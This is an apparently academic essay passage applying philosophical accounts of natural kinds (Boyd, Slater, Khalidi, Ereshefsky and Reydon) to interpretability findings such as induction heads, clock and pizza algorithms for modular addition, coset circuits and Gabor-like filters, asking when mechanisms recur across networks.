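A single-layer transformer is a counterexample to this premise. Engineers could train it on the same text and for the same task as a larger model. But an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so whatever causes induction heads to form in deeper models cannot produce the same two-layer circuit in a single-layer one.

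In less clear cases, the premise is a matter of probability. Let c be the probability that the cause operates in the new network. Let p be the chance of finding the cluster if it does, and q the chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of finding the cluster is then cp + (1 − c)q. If c is 0.6, p is 0.95 and q is 0.1, the overall chance is 0.61. Studying another hundred networks in which the cause is known to operate might show that p is close to 1, but this would raise the overall chance only to about 0.64. To improve the prediction much further, researchers would need to know more about how the developer designed and trained the new network.

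## Other accounts of natural kinds, and functional kinds

Researchers can often show that a group of properties recurs in many models long before they can explain why. Boyd's account is little help at that stage, because it makes whatever causes the properties to occur together part of what a kind is. Other philosophers have loosened or dropped this requirement.

### Slater's objections to requiring a cause

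Slater argues that a sustaining cause is neither sufficient nor necessary for the sort of clustering that supports inference.

To show that a cause isn't sufficient for stability, he describes the thermostat in his guest room. It is clearly a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the temperature steady only while it has power. He could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails, but the robot might fail too, and so might a second robot that monitors the first. Identifying a mechanism therefore isn't enough to show that a cluster is stable, because one must also show that the mechanism will keep working in the relevant conditions.

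He adds a regress argument that he takes from Craver. The liver cells of two people owe their properties to physically separate mechanisms, which Boyd's account has to treat as two instances of one kind of mechanism. But if things form a kind only when one kind of mechanism sustains them, those mechanisms form a kind only when a further kind of mechanism sustains them, and so on. Researchers face the same difficulty if they claim that the same cause produced induction heads in two separate training runs, because they need some way to tell when two causes are the same.

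To show that a kind doesn't need a cause that keeps its properties together, Slater considers a species of bird in which short beaks and long beaks both work better than medium ones. Natural selection is pushing beak lengths apart, which is the opposite of homeostasis, and may eventually split the species in two. A conservationist can still rely this year on what she knows about the species. In other cases, properties stay together only because nothing has disturbed them, and Slater thinks it odd to call the absence of a disturbance a mechanism.

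Boyd's defenders can answer part of this by reading "mechanism" loosely, as Boyd did. They could also require a reliable cause, meaning one that keeps working in the conditions that matter. Slater anticipates this requirement and replies that it brings their account close to his own, since their account then depends mainly on reliability.

### Properties that form a clique

His own account keeps the cluster but replaces the cause with stability. This stability is like that of a group of friends. If Peg, Quinn and Ralph are at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too. They may all leave five minutes later, but wherever some of them go, the others tend to go too.

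Properties can be related in the same way. A cluster of properties is stable if, for many smaller groups of properties drawn from it, a thing that has all the properties in the group probably has most of the properties in the cluster. If the properties of induction heads form a stable cluster, researchers could predict a head's effect on the output from its attention pattern, or the pattern from the effect.

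The relation must also survive changes in circumstances, but only changes that matter to the field. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have held that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A, apparently because the small band that crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the gene variant for type B. Slightly different weather twelve thousand years ago might have changed which blood types their descendants have. An emergency doctor can ignore this possibility, because nothing she does to a patient will alter what happened then.

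So a cluster can be a natural kind for one field but not for another. Fields may also differ in how many properties a cluster must contain and how reliably some of them must indicate the rest. In interpretability, a company that only fine-tunes its own model needs a cluster to remain stable when the fine-tuning data changes. Someone who wants to make predictions about other companies' models needs it to remain stable across changes of architecture and training data as well. Slater's range of relevant changes thus functions much like a reference class.

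### Properties nobody has noticed yet

Onishi and Serpico object that an account without causes can't justify some inferences that scientists rightly make. In 2013, biologists reported that a young planthopper, a jumping insect, has tiny gears on its hind legs that synchronise the legs when it jumps. Anyone who finds such gears in one young planthopper should expect them in others, because something so intricate is unlikely to be an accident. But the gears were not among the properties that biologists already knew to cluster, so the stability of that cluster gives no reason to expect them.

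Slater could answer that when biologists find a new organ in one insect, they usually find it in the rest of the species, and that this pattern is itself stable. This seems reasonable for insects, which entomologists have dissected for centuries. The answer is weaker for attention heads, because there is hardly any record of how often an unexpected function discovered in one model's induction head is also found in induction heads in other models.

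Their second objection concerns things whose properties change with conditions. Solid gold and molten gold have different properties. Listing a stable cluster of properties for each temperature wouldn't alone explain why both clusters describe gold, or let a chemist predict one from the other. Similarly, a list of what a component does on English prose doesn't help much in predicting what it will do on computer code, unless researchers know how the component works.

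### Kinds as nodes in causal networks

Khalidi's account of natural kinds still relies on causation but drops the requirement of a mechanism. In his view, causal links between properties explain why knowing that something is beryllium lets us predict its other properties, such as a melting point of 1,560 kelvin, while knowing that it weighs one kilogram doesn't.

A graph can represent these links, with a node for each property and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A natural kind is a node, or a small group of nodes, with many outgoing arrows, in a pattern that recurs in the world. Gold's atomic number of 79, together with a mass number at which the nucleus is stable, helps cause many other properties, such as the size of the atom. Some effects also need background conditions, such as the presence of many atoms, without which gold has no melting point.

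Boyd's clusters then become a special case, in which a mechanism maintains the properties. In other cases, one property may cause a second, which causes a third. Khalidi is willing to count even a property that regularly causes just one other as a very simple kind, though Mill would have rejected this. Khalidi also admits that his account has a gap in fundamental physics, where an electron's mass, charge and spin occur together with no known cause.

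He criticises accounts like Slater's for not explaining why some clusters are so useful. He cites an argument by the philosopher Olivier Lemeire that clustering may be enough for inductive inference but not for explanation. If so, someone who only wants to predict what a new model contains may not need to know why some clusters are so useful.

Onishi and Serpico object to causal networks for a different reason, which is that the same causal facts can be drawn as different graphs. Suppose Q₁ produces P whenever either Q₂ or Q₃ is also present. One could draw a single node for "Q₁ with Q₂ or Q₃", separate nodes for "Q₁ with Q₂" and "Q₁ with Q₃", or a node for Q₁ alone with the others as background conditions. The number of nodes depends on this choice, and the number of kinds may too.

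Circuits could easily raise this problem. Suppose a copying head works if either of two quite different components supplies it with a record of the previous token. Someone who wants to predict the model's output could treat both arrangements as one kind of circuit, while someone who wants to disable the circuit might need to treat them as two. Onishi and Serpico conclude that any account that divides kinds by their causes will depend partly on human interests, but that the world still determines whether a given division serves a given interest.

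### Kinds that working scientists use

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory leaves out some kinds that successful science recognizes and admits others that scientists reject. They think a theory of natural kinds should match the classifications of successful science.

One omission is the standard way of sorting microbes into species. Microbiologists build a family tree from a genetic marker, then compare the organisms' DNA, usually requiring about 70% similarity, and finally check as many observable traits as they can. They aim to find stable groups that are easy to identify, and make no claim about what causes the groups. According to Ereshefsky and Reydon, microbiologists use the 70% figure because genetic similarity and similarity of traits tend to coincide there, not because a theory requires it.

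Boyd's theory also accounts poorly for lasting differences between members of a kind. Caterpillars and butterflies belong to the same species, and biologists need to explain how they differ as well as what they share. Curve detectors might be a comparable case, since the detectors in one model are tuned to different orientations. Someone who finds one tuned to 45 degrees should expect to find others tuned to other angles, and a list of what all the detectors have in common would leave out this variation.

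Ereshefsky and Reydon argue that Boyd's theory admits some kinds it should not. If two unrelated lineages evolved very similar organisms, they say, the theory would place them in one species, whereas biologists who classify by ancestry would recognise two.

Their alternative is to judge the whole practice that produces a classification, which they call a classificatory program. It consists of the classification itself, rules for sorting things, and the aims that justify those rules. It identifies natural kinds if it passes three tests:

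- The sorting rules must serve the aims. One school of taxonomy failed here because it wanted to avoid all theoretical assumptions, yet had to make some in order to choose which similarities to count.
- The rules or the aims must be empirically testable.
- The program must not be losing to a rival. Biologists once put two kinds of fruit fly in a single species because they looked alike, until a rule based on interbreeding separated them.

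Khalidi replies that some scientific classifications are merely convenient, so a theory of kinds needn't accommodate them. He again cites Lemeire, who points out that even scientists who use the microbial scheme call it pragmatic. The scheme may be less of a problem than either side suggests. If the threshold marks where genes and traits start to go together, then a biologist who knows a microbe's species can infer something about its traits, and Slater could accept the species as a stable cluster.

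Ereshefsky and Reydon deny that all natural kinds must support induction, which is a larger difficulty for anyone interested in prediction. A catalogue of circuits could pass their three tests because it helped researchers label parts of models consistently, and still be useless for predicting what the next model contains.

### Grouping things by what they do

A functional kind groups things by what they do, whatever they are made of. Clocks are one example, and components that copy repeated text would be another in language models. Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different structures can perform it.

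Ereshefsky and Reydon give the example of genes. Molecular biologists identify a gene partly by its role in making a cell product. One stretch of DNA may contribute to several products, and several stretches may contribute to one, so no single structure corresponds to the role. Khalidi gives the example of male and female. In humans, sex depends mainly on the X and Y chromosomes, whereas in many reptiles it depends on environmental conditions, often temperature. Natural selection has nevertheless maintained the two sexes across a very wide range of animals. Male and female thus have a place in the causal order even though the members of each kind don't share an internal mechanism.

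Some philosophers doubt that multiple realisation is as common as this suggests. They argue that any two things will seem to do the same job if described vaguely enough. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, defends multiple realisation by comparing the early stages of vision in different species. He argues that different physical mechanisms converge on the same functional properties at several levels, and that one can see this without using artificially coarse descriptions. He also thinks such convergence is compatible with general constraints on how cognitive systems evolve.

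Buckner is more sceptical in *Functional kinds*. Philosophers used to connect functional kinds with scientific laws, but many now think that laws suit psychology and biology poorly. Weiskopf proposes using models instead, so that the natural kinds of psychology are roughly the functional properties that appear in many successful models of cognition. Buckner questions whether the functional approach can do without laws. This matters for inference because a law about everything with a certain function would also cover the next case, while a model that succeeds for fifty systems might succeed in each for a different reason.

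Knowing a thing's function lets someone infer some things about it, but not others. To keep time, a clock must contain something that changes at a steady rate. That could be a pendulum or a quartz crystal, and the difference matters at sea, where the rolling of the ship upsets a pendulum.

A component that copies repeated text must likewise get information about the earlier text from somewhere. One can infer that attention is involved if the component is in a transformer, but this inference relies on the architecture as well as the function. The function also doesn't determine how the component behaves in cases researchers haven't observed. For example, two components might copy short passages equally well, but only one might still work when the first occurrence is 50,000 tokens back, or when a few words have changed.

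A purely functional grouping therefore supports few inferences beyond the function itself and whatever the function requires. It would support many more if a given architecture had only one practical way to perform the function, because finding the function would then be good evidence of the wiring. Weiskopf's examples from vision give us reason not to assume this, since several ways of doing the same job seem to have evolved.

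### Fifty models and a fifty-first

An invented case shows where these accounts differ. Suppose researchers examine fifty language models and find that each has one component that copies repeated text, sits in the first half of the network, and helps to close brackets in computer code. Hardly any other component has more than one of these properties, and nobody knows why they occur together. Another company then releases a fifty-first model.

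The researchers want to predict whether the new model has a copying component and, if so, whether that component has the other two properties.

| Account | Will the new model have a copying component? | If so, will it have the other two properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Essences | No answer | Only if a shared essence explains them |
| Causal clusters (Boyd) | Yes, if the cause behind the first fifty operates here too | Yes, if the cause that links them operates here too |
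| Stable clusters | No answer | Probably, within the range where the cluster is stable |
| Causal networks | Yes, if the causes of copying are present | Yes, if causal links connect them to copying |
| Classificatory programs | No answer | No answer, unless prediction is one of the program's aims |
| Function alone | No answer | No reason to expect it |

An essentialist can say little before finding an essence. Even then, knowing the essence wouldn't tell us whether the new model has a copying component, just as knowing gold's atomic number doesn't tell us whether a particular hill contains gold.

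On Boyd's account, the recurrence is a reason to look for a cause. Until researchers find it, they can only argue that the new model resembles the old ones and so probably shares the cause. On Khalidi's account, they would look at the links between the properties. If copying enables the component to close brackets, a copying component in the new model should also close them, given similar background conditions. If the two abilities have separate causes, the new model could have one without the other.

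Slater's account gives the most definite answer about the other two properties. Fifty cases with hardly any exceptions are good evidence of a stable cluster, at least across the ways in which the fifty models differ. But the account doesn't settle whether the component will be there at all. Similarly, you can know that Tim usually comes to the mall with Peg without knowing whether either of them will come on Saturday.

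Ereshefsky and Reydon would ask what the label "copying component" is for and whether a rival classification serves that purpose better. The label could pass their tests without implying any prediction. Someone who groups the components only by function can expect a new copying component to do what copying requires, which doesn't include closing brackets.

Slater discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that seems to count against any confident prediction. In it, a roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row, and we watch the first fifty spins. If we know that the wheel is unbiased, we have no reason to expect red on the fifty-first. Peacocke concludes that induction requires a commitment to some condition that explains the regularity. Slater answers that the regularity's stability is what matters, and that a regularity can arise by luck and still last.

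Peacocke stipulates that we know the wheel is fair, whereas the researchers don't know why the component recurs in the fifty models. A fair wheel with 18 red pockets out of 37 would land on red fifty times in a row with probability (18/37)⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10 million billion. If we didn't know the wheel was fair, and initially thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that it always landed on red, fifty reds should make us almost certain that it does. The fifty models are similarly strong evidence of some common cause, provided that they aren't copies of one another and that the component wouldn't easily arise by chance.

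This evidence doesn't identify the cause, which might be as local as a public dataset that all fifty developers used. The researchers could ignore this problem if the fifty models were a random sample from a population that included the new one, because they could then be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of that population lacked the component. But if the fifty models have between 100 million and 10 billion weights, and the new one has a trillion and a different training set, the new model lies outside the range in which anyone has shown the cluster to be stable. To extend the prediction that far, the researchers would have to identify the common cause or examine the new model's internals.

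## When two networks have the same mechanism

The invented case of the fifty models depended on the assumption that components in different models were the same "copying component". Researchers have to decide what makes two components the same before they can count how many models share one, and different criteria can give different counts.

### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

Suppose two people work out 17 × 24. One does long multiplication and the other adds up twenty-four 17s. Both get 408, so their behaviour is the same, but their algorithms differ. A pocket calculator that did long multiplication would share the first person's algorithm but not the implementation, since it would use transistors instead of pencil and paper.

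Two networks have the same behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They use the same algorithm if they also go through the same intermediate steps, and they have the same implementation if matching parts carry out those steps through matching weights. Networks with the same implementation have the same algorithm, and networks with the same algorithm have the same behaviour, but the reverse is not always true. There are many levels in between, because one can describe an algorithm in more or less detail.

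Even sameness of behaviour is relative to the inputs somebody has tried. This matters a good deal for induction heads.

### Two definitions of an induction head

Researchers at Anthropic defined induction heads in two ways. Their mechanistic definition came from small models with two layers of attention heads and little else, in which they could trace how an earlier head supplies the information an induction head needs. Their behavioural definition does not require knowing how the heads are connected, so researchers can apply it to much larger models.

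The behavioural test uses a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. One score measures how strongly the head attends, at each repeated token, to the token that followed it the first time. The other measures how much the head's output raises the probability of that token compared with all the others.

Random tokens have no grammar or topic, so repetition is nearly the only thing that can help the model predict them. A high score on this test is therefore good evidence that a head uses repetition, but it reveals little about what the head does with ordinary text. For example, when the same sentence appears in two languages, some heads that pass the test attend to the corresponding word in the earlier version, even where the word order differs. Such heads may do something more complicated whenever the text allows it, and fall back on copying when nothing else works.

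Another example comes from the smallest version of GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Four of the heads involved score in the top 10% of the model's heads on both measures, but they have two different roles. Two help output the name directly. The other two respond to the repetition of "John" and affect the first pair through an intermediate set of heads. A researcher who relied on the random-token test would put all four in one group.

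The test may also miss some heads. GPT-2 contains heads that depend heavily on distant text but score low on the test, and it isn't clear what they do. The mechanistic definition is incomplete too. Even in the two-layer models, the standard two-head account leaves out many paths that contribute to an induction head's behaviour, and some heads match several preceding tokens instead of one.

If someone reports induction heads in twenty models after using only the random-token test, they have shown only that the models have heads that behave alike on repeated random tokens. It is reasonable to suspect that the heads are also wired similarly, but that needs separate evidence.

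### Five ways for circuits to correspond

Trott proposes a finer set of comparisons. He borrows the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers match cells by several criteria, including gene expression, apparent function, timing and connections. His five "axes of correspondence" for parts of language models are:

- Functional: the components do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
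- Positional: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they connect to other components in a similar way.
- Configurational: they correspond to a similar region or geometric arrangement in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers the objection that function alone should settle whether two circuits are the same. He accepts that a shared function is probably the only strict requirement, but argues that matches on the other axes would make the claim more convincing. He judges from earlier research that induction heads do well on the first four axes.

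Trott says that induction heads share one of those four, their relations to other heads, "by definition", since an induction circuit includes a head that attends to the previous token. A match in these relations therefore counts as evidence only if researchers identify the heads some other way, such as by the random-token test.

### When previous-token heads appear, and where

Trott's experiment on previous-token heads can be read as a test of how many properties cluster, although he didn't describe it that way. He started with an attention pattern and tested whether heads with that pattern also had similar timing and position.

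For each head and each sentence, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. In a four-token sentence, shares of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.8. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott scored the heads at 16 points during the training of his 36 Pythia models, which came in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights.

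He then took the highest-scoring head in each model at each point. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in these top scores across all the models (R² = 0.95). The scores began to rise at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Trajectories from models of the same size with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

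The R² is a little less impressive than it sounds, because if every model starts with a low score and ends with a high one, any curve that rises at about the right time will fit well. At most four of the 16 measurements came after step 1,000, so the study can't date the rise very precisely. Trott also found that larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. The peaks may be higher partly because each is the maximum across a model's heads, and larger models have more heads.

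Position varied even among models of the same size. In the 14-million-weight model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers but showed little other pattern. The results for position also changed when Trott measured attention in another way, but the results for timing held up.

Among these models, the attention pattern predicts timing well but position only loosely. Trott measured only attention, so we don't yet know whether the heads have similar effects on the output or similar connections to other heads. Those properties matter most for calling them the same mechanism.

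Timing may not be specific to these heads. Trott cites several studies in which various specialised circuits began to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. If most kinds of head form at about that time, the shared timing reflects how language models train in general, so it gives little support for treating previous-token heads as a kind. Someone who has only the finished model also can't use timing as evidence. A more informative test would be to ablate the previous-token heads in all 36 models and check whether the induction heads stopped working.

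### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers can compare algorithms much more closely in tiny networks that do arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). With a modulus of 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, and researchers can check every one. If two networks always give the right answer, they behave identically on the task, so any difference between them must lie in how they compute the answer.

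Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on this task and described what researchers now call the "clock" algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, set it out in three steps:

1. The network places each number on a circle. For a modulus p, the number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, fixes how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
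2. It adds the angles of the two inputs, using identities such as cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)).
3. It gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

The second step requires the network to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs. Attention can do this, but ordinary layers of neurons can't easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a second network whose attention was fixed to give the inputs equal weight. This network also learned to add perfectly, but by a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm.

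A pizza network also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, which is half of the answer, 8. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which "slice" the midpoint falls in. This takes only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The score for a candidate c is approximately

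|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on the gap between the inputs. It is about 0.87 for 3 and 5, but zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum, so a single pizza can't distinguish the two pairs. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another.

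When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's outputs, while the clock formula explained about 75%. With only three of its circles left, the fixed-attention network got 91.4% of sums right, while the network with ordinary attention still got all of them right.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate strengths of attention. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before clocks became more common. Some networks may have combined the two. By a strict standard, most were neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. In others the numbers lay along lines or more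 complicated curves, which the team left for future work. At this level of description, we shouldn't expect the next network to use the algorithm found in the first.

### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is the simplest case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo 59 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S₅, since one rearrangement followed by another gives a third.

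*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the usual training set-up for S₅. The network trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs of rearrangements, and must then give the right combination for the other 8,640. Each rearrangement in those pairs also appears in the training data, but the pairings are new, so a network that has only memorised its training examples will fail.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used tasks like this to test whether networks converge on the same solution. The paper proposed that networks use mathematical representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate c. Each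 candidate's score is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The score is highest when c is correct, because the matrices then cancel to leave the identity matrix.

The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm but differed in the representations they learned. Over 50 seeds on S₅, networks most often learned two particular representations, but both the choice and the number of representations varied. The team found evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

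In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. In their account, neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that together make up a group. One coset in S₅ contains the 24 rearrangements that put object 1 in position 5. A neuron adds a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. There are 25 ways to pair an object with a position, and knowing whether each object is in each position identifies the rearrangement.

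Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the networks' outputs correlate with the traces of certain matrices, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation. They also looked for the matrices and found them only in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number that indicates whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps.

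Their best evidence came from changing how the network's neurons handle negative sums. The neurons normally turn these into zero, which destroys some information about whether the two numbers cancelled. If the coset account is right, using the absolute value instead should help, since any nonzero sum would then produce a signal. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the average error measure fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement, so the coset account seems better supported, though the two teams still disagree about whether the networks contain the larger matrices.

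This disagreement also affects which circuits count as recurring. For one family of cosets in S₅, the neurons line up with one representation in some runs and a different one in others. Someone who classifies circuits by representation would report two different circuits, while classifying them by coset would give one circuit that recurs across runs.

### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number below 91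 belongs to both cosets.

This can't work exactly for a modulus of 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together once one rearranges the circle to suit a neuron's frequency. Each neuron narrows the answer down to one such set. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap.

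The abstract description does lead to new predictions. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds up m waves with randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer will beat every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. Setting ρ at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and only seven for 590. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But there was an exception. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding of the inputs used every available frequency, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59. The team could say what triggers the change but not why it happens, so the prediction holds for a narrower reference class than "networks that add".

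Part of the claimed unity also comes from how approximate cosets are defined. A neuron whose response is a wave will be positive along some stretch of the circle, and any such stretch counts as an approximate coset, so neurons that respond in waves must fire on approximate cosets. The waves are a real finding, and so is the result that networks trained on a modulus of 66, which does have factors, favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. For groups of rearrangements, McCracken and colleagues rely on Stander and colleagues' results, and they only conjecture that the account extends to all other groups.

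Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), denying that the networks labelled clocks and pizzas use different algorithms. If the clock account were right, the combined inputs should lie on the edge of a circle, whereas in a pizza they should fill a disc. The team took one trained network of each type from Zhong and colleagues' published collection, grouped the neurons by frequency, and found the disc in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result, and the team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

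Another design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them together first, produced the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a projection of this surface, like the shadow of an object, and count both as members of one family. That is mathematically correct, but whether they are the same mechanism depends on how similar the two shapes must be for the purpose.

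The shared disc doesn't remove every difference either. Zhong and colleagues scored networks from 0 to 1 on how little the strength of the correct output depended on the gap between the inputs. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85, so anyone who wants to predict which sums will produce weak outputs still has a reason to distinguish the two.

### Which description predicts the most

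Whether the mechanism for modular addition recurs therefore depends on how one describes it.

| Description | Do separately trained networks match? | What else does a match predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly modulo 59 | Yes | Almost nothing about the network's internals |
| Combines approximate cosets | Yes, in the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested | Wave-like responses in the first layer and, in most designs, a small number of frequencies |
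| Follows the clock or pizza formula | Only with similar attention and width, and many networks fit neither | Which pairs give weak outputs, and how removing circles affects accuracy |
| Uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | Varies with the seed | With the right formula, most of the output for every pair |

To be useful for prediction, a description of a mechanism has to be both informative and likely to apply to other networks. The most detailed description would predict nearly everything, but the next network probably won't fit it. Researchers would learn hardly anything new from the coarsest description, though it fits every successful network.

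The best balance depends on what the researcher already knows. Suppose a coarse description fits every network and predicts two further properties, while a finer one fits 30% of networks and predicts five. For a network that nobody has opened, the coarse description correctly predicts two properties, and the finer one predicts 1.5 on average. Once a researcher has confirmed that the finer description fits, it predicts all five. So a coarse account of the algorithm is usually the better guide to whether a mechanism will turn up, and a finer one is the better guide to its other properties after somebody has found it. (Whether this makes the boundaries of a mechanism a matter of interest is a separate question.)

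By this standard, descriptions at the level of the algorithm support the most inferences if they name the intermediate steps and the architectures they apply to, but they are hard to establish. Stander and colleagues had networks with one hidden layer, a complete list of possible inputs and well-developed mathematics for describing those inputs, and they still disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about what the same type of network was doing. Nobody can test every input to a large language model, and a high score on repeated random tokens is much weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than the interventions Stander and colleagues needed.

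## Gabor-like filters in the first layer

Mechanisms are easiest to compare in the first layer of a vision model. Its filters act directly on pixels, so a researcher can display a filter's weights as a small picture and see what it responds to. Many of the striped filters closely match a formula called the Gabor function.

### The Gabor function

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines a Gabor filter as a wave multiplied by a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, envelope. In the usual notation, its weight at the point (x, y) is

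g(x, y) = exp(−(x'² + γ²y'²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx'/λ + ψ)

Here x' = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance across the stripes, and y' = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the distance along them. The exponential is the envelope and the cosine is the wave. Five numbers control the shape:

- θ (orientation) rotates the whole pattern.
- λ (wavelength) is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- ψ (phase) shifts the stripes sideways. At 0° a bright stripe runs through the centre, so the filter responds to a bar. At −90° the border between dark and bright runs through the centre, so it responds to an edge.
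- σ (size) is the width of the envelope. A wide envelope with a short wavelength leaves room for many stripes.
- γ (aspect ratio) stretches the envelope along the stripes if it is less than 1.

*Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses filters with an aspect ratio of 0.5 and two to four stripes, because cells in the early visual cortex of animals respond similarly.

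A small example shows why these filters are selective. With θ = 0°, λ = 4, ψ = −90°, σ = 1 and γ = 1, the formula gives these weights on a patch of three by three pixels:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Centre | −0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Bottom | −0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

The filter's response is the sum of each weight multiplied by the brightness of its pixel. If the right-hand column is bright (1) and the rest of the patch is dark (0), the edge is vertical and the response is 0.37 + 0.61 + 0.37, or about 1.3. If only the bottom row is bright, the edge is horizontal and the response is −0.37 + 0 + 0.37 = 0. A horizontal edge always gives zero, because brightness is constant along each row and the row's negative and positive weights cancel. A diagonal edge, with only the three pixels around the bottom right corner bright, gives about 1.0, so the response falls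 gradually as the edge turns from vertical to horizontal.

### Properties that occur together

A Gabor-like filter is localised (it responds to a small area of the image), oriented, and band-limited (it responds to stripes within a certain range of widths). These properties don't imply each other. A round blob is localised but has no orientation, and a grating that covers the whole image has an orientation and a wavelength but isn't localised. Their co-occurrence is therefore contingent, as Boyd's account requires. However, a convolutional network's architecture guarantees some localisation, since a filter can't extend beyond its own small grid.

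The layer as a whole has two more properties, neither of which follows from the presence of a single Gabor filter. Its Gabor filters cover a range of orientations, and it also contains colour blobs, which respond to patches of colour and have no stripes.

### How widely the filters recur

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, reported that networks trained on natural images all tend to learn first-layer features resembling Gabor filters or colour blobs. This happened with different image datasets and quite different training objectives, including some that used no labels. The filters were so common that researchers who got anything else suspected a software bug or poor training settings. This may inflate the evidence a little, because if researchers discard every network without Gabor filters, they will publish only networks that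 have them.

Yosinski and colleagues also tested whether these features are useful for other tasks. They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the early layers of one network, froze them, and trained new later layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two copied layers, the new network was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on that half. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more clearly with four to seven. But the two tasks were rather similar, because a random split puts some kinds of cat in each half.

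*The Shape of Events* (2026) displays all 64 first-layer filters of a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, and finds Gabor-like edge detectors among them. It also describes networks trained to imitate a model that had learned from event data, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. A network trained only by imitation had noticeably smoother filters, while one also trained on ordinary labels had filters much like the usual ones, so the training signal can affect the details of the filters.

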